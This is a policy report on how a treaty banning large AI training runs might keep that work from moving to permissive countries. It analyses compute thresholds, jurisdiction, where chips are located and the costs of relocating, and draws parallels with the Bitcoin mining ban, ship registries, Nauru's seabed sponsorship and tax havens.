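# International agreements to keep prohibited AI development from moving to permissive countries

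## The relocation problem and where AI compute stands today

In AI governance, relocation means moving AI training or research that some states have prohibited to a state that still allows it. The problem arises under any rule on dangerous AI development that not all states accept. A state that takes in such work, whether by choice or because it cannot police its own data centres, is a haven. Tax, shipping and banking have all had havens, and governments mostly tried to deal with them after the business had moved there. For AI, states could still agree on a pre-emptive treaty that binds possible hosts before the work arrives, when they would give up little by promising to refuse it.

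Suppose forty states agree to ban any AI training run that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company in one of them wants to do a run five times that size. It rents 25,000 chips from a data-centre operator in a country that has not signed the agreement, and its engineers send the code and training data over the internet. Two months later they download the finished model, a file that fits on an ordinary hard disk. If no operator there has enough chips to rent, the company can pay for a new data centre and wait about two years. Either way, the host country has not violated any commitment.

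In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), a United Nations University article, Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may continue their work in a country with fewer restrictions. Marwala names no developer that has done so, and the article is about ordinary regulation. A ban should give developers a stronger reason to move, because a company can pay for an audit and stay where it is, but it can't make prohibited work legal by spending more on compliance.

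### Training runs and the chips they need

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The model starts as a large set of numbers, its parameters, with more or less random values. Software runs batches of examples through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers measure the size of a run by how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. Compute means computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

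One chip would need centuries to complete a large training run, so developers divide the work among thousands. The chips must frequently combine their corrections to the model. The biggest models also do not fit in a single chip's memory, so chips must pass intermediate results to each other within each step. Because slow connections leave expensive hardware idle, developers prefer to put the chips in one building, or in a few buildings with very fast links between them.

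Training doesn't involve exchanging data with users, so it can take place a continent away from the nearest customer if the site has chips and electricity. Operators benefit from running the finished model (inference) closer to customers, who are waiting for each answer. A training ban doesn't restrict inference, the part of the business that most needs to be near its market.

How big a haven has to be depends on where a treaty draws its line. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and found that the suggested thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. A rough conversion turns these numbers into hardware. An H100, the chip that Nvidia launched as its flagship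 for 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so one chip delivers

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²¹ FLOP a month.

A single chip therefore reaches Miotti and Wasil's threshold in a month. Reaching Bilge's in the same time takes a hundred chips, or thirteen standard servers, which almost any country with a steady power supply could house. Reaching PauseAI's takes ten thousand chips, which need a purpose-built hall with a large grid connection.

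The compute threshold would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given model requires. The proposals in the review expect regular revisions. Miotti and Wasil want the parties to meet at least once a year to make them, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think that every couple of months may be necessary. Each time the threshold falls, more countries could host a prohibited training run. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers doubt whether compute is a suitable measure at all, since the link between training compute and a model's abilities is an observed regularity rather than a law of nature. Drafters use it anyway because governments can count and withhold chips, which are physical objects made by a handful of suppliers.

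### Who has authority over a data centre abroad

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may apply its rules to a case like the one above. It may regulate whatever happens on its territory, including in every data centre there, whoever owns it. It may also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad, on the basis of their nationality. Some states also claim authority over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home, a more contentious doctrine that American courts developed in competition cases.

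States hold these powers very unevenly. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, observe that the United States has jurisdiction over the leading developers and the European Union over a market where developers want to sell, while a country with neither would have to regulate through the computers on its own territory. They add that a law aimed at computers in another country is hard to enforce and that other states may contest it. The forty states in the example could fine the company, prosecute engineers who stayed at home or came back, and keep the model off their markets, but their inspectors would need the host's permission to enter the building and switch off the machines.

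The treaty among the forty would not supply that permission either. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets out how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Under Article 35, a non-party is bound by an obligation only if it accepts it expressly and in writing. For most purposes, then, a would-be host has to agree, and the exceptions are narrow. A rule can become custom that binds everyone, but this normally takes wide and consistent practice. The UN Security Council can also impose duties on all members if none of its five permanent members objects.

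### Where the chips are

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. The newest estimate, from October 2026, is in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. It uses customs records to estimate that, since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the 2025 shares at about 75 and 14 per cent, with the European Union below 5 per cent. It counts computing clusters, while Epoch tracks chip deliveries, so the figures should not match exactly. Both estimates leave between a tenth and a fifth of the total for all countries other than the United States and China.

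Even wealthy countries can lack major AI clusters. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI cluster in operation, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and all of Europe's major reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana.

The Gulf is catching up by building quickly. The same paper modelled the returns on a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and ranked the United Arab Emirates first, chiefly because a large project there takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, against 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. The ranking leaves out the war with Iran, and in the paper's scenario of a prolonged conflict the Emirates fall to sixth place. The country started from a low base. In October 2023, a census of six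 large cloud providers by Lehdonvirta and colleagues found three cloud regions (clusters of data centres) in the Emirates, none of which offered the graphics chips on which AI runs. The census left out private clusters, so the true starting point may have been a little higher.

Southeast Asia is both a buyer of chips and a route for them. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, cites press reports that Megaspeed International, the region's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, bought $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025, and says the company's owners may have ties to China. Epoch AI compared two sets of trade records for 2024–25 and found that China registered $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia registered $0.6 billion leaving for China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling but does not prove it. Chips that count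 as Malaysian on paper may be running in Chinese data centres, so any national total for the region is somewhat suspect.

Most states have almost no AI compute. The 2023 census found cloud regions in only 39 countries and AI-capable chips in 30 of them, with nearly half of the AI-capable regions in the United States and China. Those figures are three years old, and the Emirates' example shows how quickly such counts can become outdated. Knowledge of individual sites is still incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to catalogue 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute.

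A country with very little AI compute can still matter. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese data centre with the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, which Epoch puts at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Ten thousand H100s, enough to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, would be less than 1 per cent of Colossus 2. A site that small could not keep up with the leading laboratories while they continue to advance, but if the major powers observed a ban, those laboratories would have stopped and the site would only need to exceed the prohibited threshold.

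*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services, so the country that hosts a cluster may not be the country that uses it. Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Nationality jurisdiction therefore gives the United States some control over many data centres abroad. If a small country rents land to one of these companies, the company answers to the US government as well as to its host.

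### When the permissive state is a large one

On current figures, the United States would be the most capable permissive country. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has declared the country opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, the administration's word for AI in general. Not everyone in Washington agrees. The same article quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. But if the United States stayed out of a treaty, the agreement would not cover about 72 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 when it took effect, and developers elsewhere would have an obvious place to relocate.

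The usual remedies would do little if the United States stayed outside the agreement. States can threaten a small haven with the loss of chips, but they can hardly threaten the country whose companies design most of them. If China alone stayed outside, the parties would still hold about nine-tenths of AI compute, but the hold-out would have its own chip industry. A treaty against relocation therefore makes most sense as an addition to an understanding between the United States and China, and would be a poor substitute for one.

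### The diplomatic position at the end of 2026

No such understanding exists, and no treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system anyone may train. The arrangements governments have so far are voluntary or concern the uses of AI more than its development. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and leading American technology firms had signed a White House accord under which the firms would police themselves. The same month, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold regular talks (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aim to prevent misunderstandings, share methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and open a direct channel for serious incidents.

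Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Two days later, a UN conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended with a decision to continue talks until 2028. Seven countries had proposed negotiating binding rules, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for the failure, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

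The nearest thing to a binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which obliges its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members. Two years later, only the European Union had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian account of the delay. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed, but signing only obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A developer in the Emirates can take a large data centre from approval to operation in a similar amount of time.

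Some developing countries suspected that talk of AI safety was a way to keep the technology from them, according to Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the negotiation of the UN's Global Digital Compact. In Goldberg's interview *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, she recalls that they feared a repeat of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states kept their weapons and the rest gave up the option. Dwan sees more agreement on safety now. Still, many of the countries that could host relocated work are developing countries, and a ban drafted by the owners of three-quarters of the world's AI compute would invite the same suspicion.

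Several proposals would go further than anything now in force. Some would forbid training above a compute threshold. Bilge's draft treaty sets an absolute limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, also relies on prohibition. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to ban superintelligence now, before another warning shot. Licensing schemes would allow large training runs under supervision. Scholefield and colleagues favour licensing, with compulsory audits above a threshold and a network of national AI safety institutes that could halt a project if its risk proved unacceptable. Trager and colleagues would have an international body certify whole countries whose regulation meets a common standard, and certified countries would restrict their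 AI trade with uncertified ones.

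## How AI development moves from one country to another

Any of these schemes would give some developers a reason to work in another country. An AI project needs a company, engineers, files, and chips in a building with enough electricity, and each of these can cross a border without the others. Sending files abroad takes minutes, but constructing a new building takes years, so how fast prohibited work can move depends mostly on whether the host country already has chips to rent out.

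### What has to move

The company itself is the easiest part to move. Many countries register a new company within days, and the owners can then transfer contracts, patents and model files to it. This alone gains them little, because the home state still has authority over the old company's chips and over any staff who are its citizens. A foreign registration becomes useful when the new company also rents computers in a haven. The home state then has no building to inspect and no domestic company to fine.

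Files are almost as easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, and a connection of ten gigabits a second carries two terabytes in under half an hour. The training data for a large language model might be fifteen trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which fill about 60 terabytes and take more than half a day to send over the same connection. Developers also regularly save the state of a training run in case of a crash. If a government stopped a run halfway, anyone with a copy of the last save could resume it abroad.

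Engineers can manage a training run from another continent, with only a small crew on site to replace failed parts. They have more legal than technical reason to move, because anyone who stays in a country with a ban risks prosecution there. Many would stay anyway because they have families and would need visas to move. Those who left would take their knowledge of the methods with them, which customs checks cannot detect, and a few dozen people might be enough to start a new company.

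Chips are fairly light for their value. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the ten thousand H100s that would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a month weigh some 160 tonnes, which two large cargo aircraft could carry. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), H100s are portable enough to smuggle, while some specialised chips, such as Cerebras's WSE-3, are much harder to steal. At the destination, the servers need a building with around 15 megawatts of power and matching cooling. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with current chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so moving the chips would cost its owner about that much for every month they were out of use.

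Renting chips abroad avoids all of this, because no person, chip or company changes country. But the developer needs thousands of free chips in one place, and operators often commit their biggest clusters to a few customers for years. A developer that can't find a free cluster has to build one or pay someone else to build it.

### The cost and speed of building abroad

In the Carnegie model that ranked the Emirates first, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how much a large technology company would earn, after costs, from building the same 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, India, South Korea, Australia and the Emirates. The data centre is on a new site and uses Nvidia's GB200 chips. The researchers add up revenue and costs over twelve years, with new chips every four, discount future money at about 6 per cent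 a year after inflation, and add a value for the business at the end of the period. They run each case twice, once with gas turbines on site until the grid connection arrives and once with the operator waiting for the grid, and average the two.

The American version of the data centre is worth roughly $10 billion. A year's delay reduces that by about $550 million, doubling the price of electricity by $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives by $338 million. Location otherwise matters little because about 80 per cent of the capital goes on computing equipment, which costs much the same everywhere. Cheap land and labour can reduce only the rest. A government that wants to attract data centres can therefore offer more value through fast permits and ready power lines than through a tax holiday.

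Few governments can offer both. The estimated time from approval to running chips is 34 months in the United Kingdom and 40 in South Korea, compared with 22 in the Emirates and 24 in the United States. Most of the other countries fall between two and three years. Individual projects vary far more. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, running after thirteen months, while the operator Colt needed six years from buying the land to open a 100-megawatt data centre in Mumbai. Confidence in the estimates outside the United States is only moderate to low, and those for India's grid rely heavily on two Colt projects. The estimates also exclude the search for land and the earliest permits, so a company starting from nothing would need longer.

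A determined builder can be much faster than these averages. Quartz (2026) reports Epoch AI's projection that xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis would take twelve months to reach a gigawatt, the fastest of five sites due to reach that size in 2026. Epoch AI measures from the first clearing of land shown in satellite images or permits. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, the original 300-megawatt Colossus took only 122 days because xAI installed it in a disused Electrolux factory.

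Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat the first Colossus as unrepresentative, partly because xAI ran gas turbines there before it had formal air permits. Running turbines without permits might be normal in a haven, since a government that wants the business can waive its own requirements. A developer that brought money, turbines and chips to a host with an empty factory and a gas pipeline could perhaps finish a data center in closer to 122 days than 22 months.

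Electricity limits how far such a host could go. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of AI demand would equal about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's, though all three could still host a few gigawatt-scale sites. The biggest site now planned, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have a capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028 (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch AI also finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a host that spent two years copying today's largest site would open it at about a tenth of the new record, so the copy would be dangerous only if a ban had stopped the leaders.

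### When moving pays

Suppose an American company plans the 100-megawatt data centre and its government announces a new safety rule. Let V be the value of the project at home without the rule, c the value that the rule destroys, L the value that the company loses by working from a less convenient country, and M the cost of moving. Staying leaves the company with V − c and leaving gives it V − L − M, so it gains by leaving only if

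c > L + M.

If the project would start a year later in the host country, L, the cost of that later start, is about $550 million. A rule requiring an audit that delays the project at home by three months costs the company $178 million, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, so the company stays. It also stays if the rule requires $20 million of paperwork a year for twelve years, which costs about $170 million in today's money at their discount rate. The paperwork would have to cost about $65 million a year to match the cost of starting later abroad. An eighteen-month wait for a licence, however, costs $877 million and would drive the company abroad unless the move itself cost more than about $330 million.

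The obstacles to moving must often be large. American companies keep most of their computing in the United States, although in the model's baseline, which ignores the war with Iran, an Emirati site is worth 3.5 per cent more than an American one, about $350 million. That difference would be a reason to build in the Emirates even without a new rule to escape, so other things, such as export permits, security and habit, must outweigh it.

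With an outright ban, staying is worth nothing and c equals V. Leaving then pays if

V > L + M,

in other words, if anything is left after the costs of working abroad. A country that builds slowly, charges double for electricity and has no skilled workforce is useless to a company escaping an audit. It may be good enough for one escaping a ban. This is why experience with ordinary regulation, under which most companies have stayed where they were, says little about a prohibition.

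Two corrections to the comparison make leaving look less attractive. V should count only what the prohibited model would earn beyond what the same chips could earn on lawful work, and the company must also account for fines, prosecutions and lost customers in the countries that ban the model. Rental makes leaving more attractive because it removes most of L and M. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that an hour on a GB200 chip costs $10. At that price, renting 25,000 chips for two months costs about $360 million, and the older H100s in the example at the start would be cheaper. A prohibited training run abroad could therefore cost less than one year's delay at a single mid-sized data centre. If a company can afford the rental, penalties and lost sales would have to deter it.

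### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Governments have some experience of banning computation. In Bitcoin mining, specialised computers compete to win new bitcoins by solving an arbitrary numerical puzzle. The industry measures computing power by the hash rate, the number of guesses per second. China had 75.5 per cent of the world's mining in September 2019 and was still the largest host when its government shut the industry down in June 2021.

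The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, tracked where the machines went. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) gives the shares just before and just after the ban, and the centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) continues the series to the following January. The last column comes from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), a survey by Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. Its figures may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

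| Share of world mining, per cent | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46 | 0 | 21.1 | 12.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 35.4 | 37.8 | 36.7 |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| Russia | 6.8 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 17.2 |

Bitcoin's global hash rate fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, roughly China's share at the time. By late December it had almost returned to its old level, so China's ban held back the industry as a whole for about half a year. Some miners would have moved anyway. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Data Finds Bitcoin Miners Shifting Away From China* reported, before the full effect of the ban was visible, that China's share had already fallen a long way by April and that Kazakhstan's had risen from 1.4 per cent in 2019. The Cambridge Centre cites research suggesting that the ban made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse.

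The United States gained the most mining. It is a rich country with cheap electricity in some states and space to plug in machines. Kazakhstan came second, but its boom was short. Its hash rate peaked in October 2021, before repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 that forced miners to stop work. The government raised taxes on mining and began closing unregistered operations. It later rationed electricity and made miners sell coins through a state-backed financial centre, according to Philpot, and by mid-2026 the country had fallen to eleventh place. A new decree with tax exemptions for miners could reverse the decline.

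Mining in China continued after the ban. Cambridge's data come from mining pools, whose members combine their computers and share the winnings. The pools recorded no activity in China in July and August 2021, then 22 per cent of the world total in September. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many miners had kept working and used foreign relay servers to disguise their location until they felt safer. This is probably also why Germany and Ireland each appeared to have over 4 per cent of world mining that August, despite little or no sign of actual mines. The miners in China used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share at 14.1 per cent in late 2025. The share has since fallen to 12.2 per cent, which Philpot attributes partly to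 police work in Xinjiang, but China still ranked third five years after the ban.

AI training would be harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining. Each mining machine works alone over a slow connection, so an owner can put ten of them in a barn. A large training run needs many chips close together and enough power to run them all. Mining also suits a weak grid. Philpot quotes an executive at Luxor who points out that miners can switch off instantly when electricity is short, which AI data centres can't yet do. Kazakhstan's power cuts would have repeatedly interrupted a training run and left expensive chips idle.

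In other respects, AI development is more mobile than cryptocurrency mining. Chinese miners owned machines that could only mine, so they had to ship them, sell them or run them illegally. An AI developer can keep its chips at home for lawful work and rent others abroad for the prohibited work. A miner also needs a host country for as long as it wants an income, whereas an AI developer needs one only until training ends and it has the model file. Kazakhstan took roughly half a year to turn against the miners who moved there. A country that took as long to turn against an AI developer would be acting after the developer had trained the model, copied it and left.

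### Training abroad and laws on personal data

Large Chinese technology companies train AI models on Nvidia chips in rented data centres in Southeast Asia, according to newspaper reports. They have kept their headquarters, engineers and customers in China and moved only the computation. American export controls have kept most of Nvidia's best chips out of China since 2022, but for years they placed few limits on renting them remotely.

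These reports are good evidence that companies can do serious AI development on rented chips, and that they turn to renting when they can't get chips at home. They are weaker evidence about what would happen under a ban. The Chinese government had no objection to the training, so the companies risked little by doing it abroad, whereas under a treaty their home government would be trying to stop them.

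The best statistical evidence on whether laws affect where computing happens concerns privacy law. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) tracks data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. During that period, 71 of those countries adopted rules on sending personal data abroad that were at least as strict as those in the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. Such rules might attract data centres, because a company that can't easily send its customers' data out of a country has a reason to process the data there.

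Data-centre openings rose by about a third after the law in economies with many consumer-facing industries, but did not change measurably in most countries. The increase was larger where electricity was cheap. Openings of data centres for cryptocurrency mining, which handle no personal data, did not change, so a general campaign for data centres is a less likely explanation. Other causes can't all be ruled out, because governments choose when to pass such laws. The main measure also counts sites regardless of size and doesn't separate AI training from other computing.

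Strict laws led companies to move computing into the countries that passed them, but only when the companies wanted to keep serving those markets. A training ban doesn't give developers the same reason to stay. Much of the text they train on is already public, and using it doesn't require them to train a model in the country where they sell it. If the parties refused to admit models from permissive countries, developers would have much less incentive to move there.

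### Whether the leading developers would leave

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or enforce harder, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad. A company that finds both compliance and evasion too burdensome can withdraw from the market. Governments also compete with each other for AI investment, so companies can bargain with one by threatening to move to another. Lancieri et al. give the example of President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which cancelled several of the previous administration's safety measures and which companies might take as an invitation to move to the United States.

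*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes some pressure for common rules among clubs of countries with similar interests, but also strong forces against such rules. It predicts that most governments will act independently on what matters most to them, including computing infrastructure, and cooperate selectively on other issues. If that is right, a company unhappy with one country's rules will usually find another country with looser ones.

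The cases cited to support the argument are less alarming than the theory. Google and Meta left China because they wouldn't comply with its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple delayed AI products in Europe. In each case, the company withheld products from a foreign market but stayed in its home country. A developer escaping a ban at home would have to leave the country where its staff, investors and best customers are. Ireland is a closer parallel. Lancieri et al. claim that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of the GDPR. But a company based in Ireland can sell throughout the European Union, whereas an AI haven could offer a lenient regulator without access to such a market.

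The best reason to think that leading developers would stay is that they could lose sales by moving. In the Carnegie model, a 5 per cent rise in steady revenue adds about 8.5 per cent to the value of a data centre, more than twice the advantage that the United Arab Emirates has over the United States. If a fall in revenue works the same way, a company that lost 5 per cent of its sales by moving would lose more than it could gain from the best location.

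Physical and legal risks also discourage developers from moving. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite one estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose to $5 million for $100 million of cover, nineteen times its previous price. Skilled workers are also harder to attract to a war zone. Even in peacetime, a host government may have legal powers to demand data or alter a company's operations, and a company with billions of dollars invested there would find it hard to refuse. A developer that had moved to escape its own government would have no other state to turn to for help.

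Capital does less to keep AI development in one country. Brookings points out that Emirati and Saudi investors have used sovereign wealth to invest in AI infrastructure, and several leading developers depend on private money. A permissive country with a large state fund could pay for the data centre itself.

The leading companies probably wouldn't emigrate if the ban covered their main markets and left their existing products alone, because they would have too much lawful business to lose. That reasoning doesn't apply to a start-up with no sales and a foreign backer, or to engineers who resign from a leading company to finish work it had to abandon. A large company could also stay where it is and rent a cluster abroad through an intermediary, which the Chinese cases show is practical, and it would keep its home market as long as nobody found out.

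## Why new and developing states might host what others forbid

A developer that rents chips abroad still needs the government there to leave it alone, and some governments would do so for money. Because a state sets the rules in its own territory, it can charge foreign companies for permission to do what their home governments forbid. Granting permission costs the state very little, and companies keep paying for as long as the law at home stays strict.

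Income from fees matters most to small states. Ten million dollars a year would be negligible in Germany's budget. Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres with fewer than 10,000 people, had a GDP of $34 million when the American Society of International Law described its plans for seabed mining, so the same fees would have added almost a third. Small states also give up less by relaxing rules. If a large country relaxes a rule to attract foreigners, its own companies benefit too, and its own people bear the results. A country with no merchant fleet, by contrast, loses little by having lenient shipping laws.

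### Ship registries

Every merchant ship needs a nationality, and the state whose flag it flies sets and enforces most of the rules on board. An open registry accepts ships whose owners have no other connection with the country. Panama began taking American ships in the 1920s, some of them passenger liners whose owners wanted to serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia followed in 1948 with a registry that former US Secretary of State Edward Stettinius helped set up. The Marshall Islands has since built one of the largest registries.

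According to Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?*, those three countries and Hong Kong account for over half of the world's maritime freight capacity, while the American share has fallen from 50 per cent in the 1950s to 0.57 per cent. Cheaper regulation was one reason, but the United States also had an unusually large fleet after the Second World War, and American crews are expensive.

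Private companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese ship registries for the two governments, and the ships never have to visit either country. Liberia's registry therefore kept earning money through the country's civil wars. An AI haven could not operate this way, because a data centre has to be in the host country and use its electricity.

### Nauru and the seabed

Nauru depended on phosphate mining for most of the twentieth century, and for some years after independence in 1968 its people were among the richest in the world. As the deposits ran down and the national trust fund lost much of its money, the government began licensing offshore banks. Hundreds of them shared one postal address and had no staff on the island. Russian officials complained that tens of billions of dollars had left their country through these banks. Nauru gave up the business in the early 2000s under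 foreign financial pressure.

Its next venture was on the floor of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, where potato-sized nodules contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority (ISA) and the sponsorship of a state that has joined the convention. The convention also reserves some areas for developing countries, which gives mining companies from rich countries a reason to seek sponsorship from a developing one.

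In 2008 Nauru sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), which now belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Nauru acknowledged in the International Seabed Authority's *Proposal to seek an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2010) that, like many developing states, it did not yet have the technology or money to mine by itself. It was also worried about paying for accidents. The American Society of International Law reports that Nauru had sponsored the company on the assumption that it could limit its liability. Nauru argued that developing countries would otherwise be unable to take part, and asked the Authority to put the question of liability to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

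In *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities* (2011), judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea concluded that a sponsoring state must pass suitable laws and supervise its company with due diligence. The state is liable for damage only if it failed in those duties and the failure caused the damage. This helped Nauru, which could protect itself by legislating. But the judges refused to set an easier standard for poor countries. An easier standard would have let companies from rich countries set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were weakest, and the judges warned that the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would endanger the protection of the sea. Poisel (2012), in *Deep Seabed Mining*, describes the result as the highest standard of due diligence for every sponsor, rich or poor. A government of Nauru's size might still be unable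 to supervise a foreign company working four kilometres under water.

The ISA gave NORI an exploration contract in 2011 but still had no rules for commercial mining. Under a 1994 agreement on the convention, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the ISA to finish the rules within two years, after which the ISA must consider an application even without them. Nauru made that request in mid-2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023 with the rules unfinished. PINA's *TMC sets June 2025 for Nauru-backed seafloor mining application* (2024) reported that the company planned to apply through Nauru in June 2025.

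Before that date, the company turned to the United States, which has never joined the convention and has its own law for licensing American companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up such permits, as Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) recounts. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied that month for a permit covering about 25,000 square kilometres. It has since expanded the application to about 65,000, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

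The ISA asked its technical committee to look for possible breaches of contract. In June 2026 NORI sued to stop the ISA from cancelling its exploration contract, which was due for renewal in July (Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*). According to The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026), the Seabed Disputes Chamber unanimously ordered the ISA to respect due process while the case continues. The orders do not settle the main dispute. The same month, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*, the ISA's council postponed the mining rules again and extended the contract. The company thus keeps its route through Nauru while it pursues the American one.

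The American application is further along. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration certified the exploration part, and on 30 September conservation groups sued over that decision (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). In November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on both exploration and commercial mining by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). By then neither the ISA nor the United States had authorised commercial mining in international waters.

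Nauru was a member of the seabed regime throughout, and this limited what it could do. It could press the ISA to move faster but could not license a mine alone. The company could bypass the ISA only because the United States, which is outside the convention, offered a permit. A treaty on AI relocation that bound every small state but not the United States would have the same gap. Small states should also expect less income from hosting, since Nauru spent seventeen years on its sponsorship of the company, which can now apply to mine without it.

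### Which countries become tax havens

Tax havens are mostly rich and well governed, which suggests that poverty alone is not enough to make a country sell permission for what others forbid. *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006) compared tax havens with other countries and territories, using a standard list of 41 havens. It measured the quality of government by averaging five World Bank indicators, including the rule of law, political stability and control of corruption. On this scale the average for all countries is 0, and most score between −2.5 and 2.5. Tax havens averaged 0.73 and other countries −0.13.

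Tax havens are also small and closer than most countries to the main sources of capital, so the economists adjusted for income, population, distance and region. In the draft, the probability that a typical country with under a million people was a tax haven rose from 24 to 63 per cent when the quality of government rose from Brazil's level to Portugal's. In the journal version, Dharmapala and Hines (2009) give 26 and 61 per cent, and they change the summary's description of the relationship from an "impact" to an "association".

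One explanation for why badly governed countries rarely become tax havens is that they would gain little by trying. American companies' investment responded much more to low taxes in well-governed countries than elsewhere, presumably because a tax rate of zero is worth little to an investor who might lose the whole investment. In the successful havens, income per head grew by 3.3 per cent a year between 1982 and 1999, against 1.4 per cent for the world.

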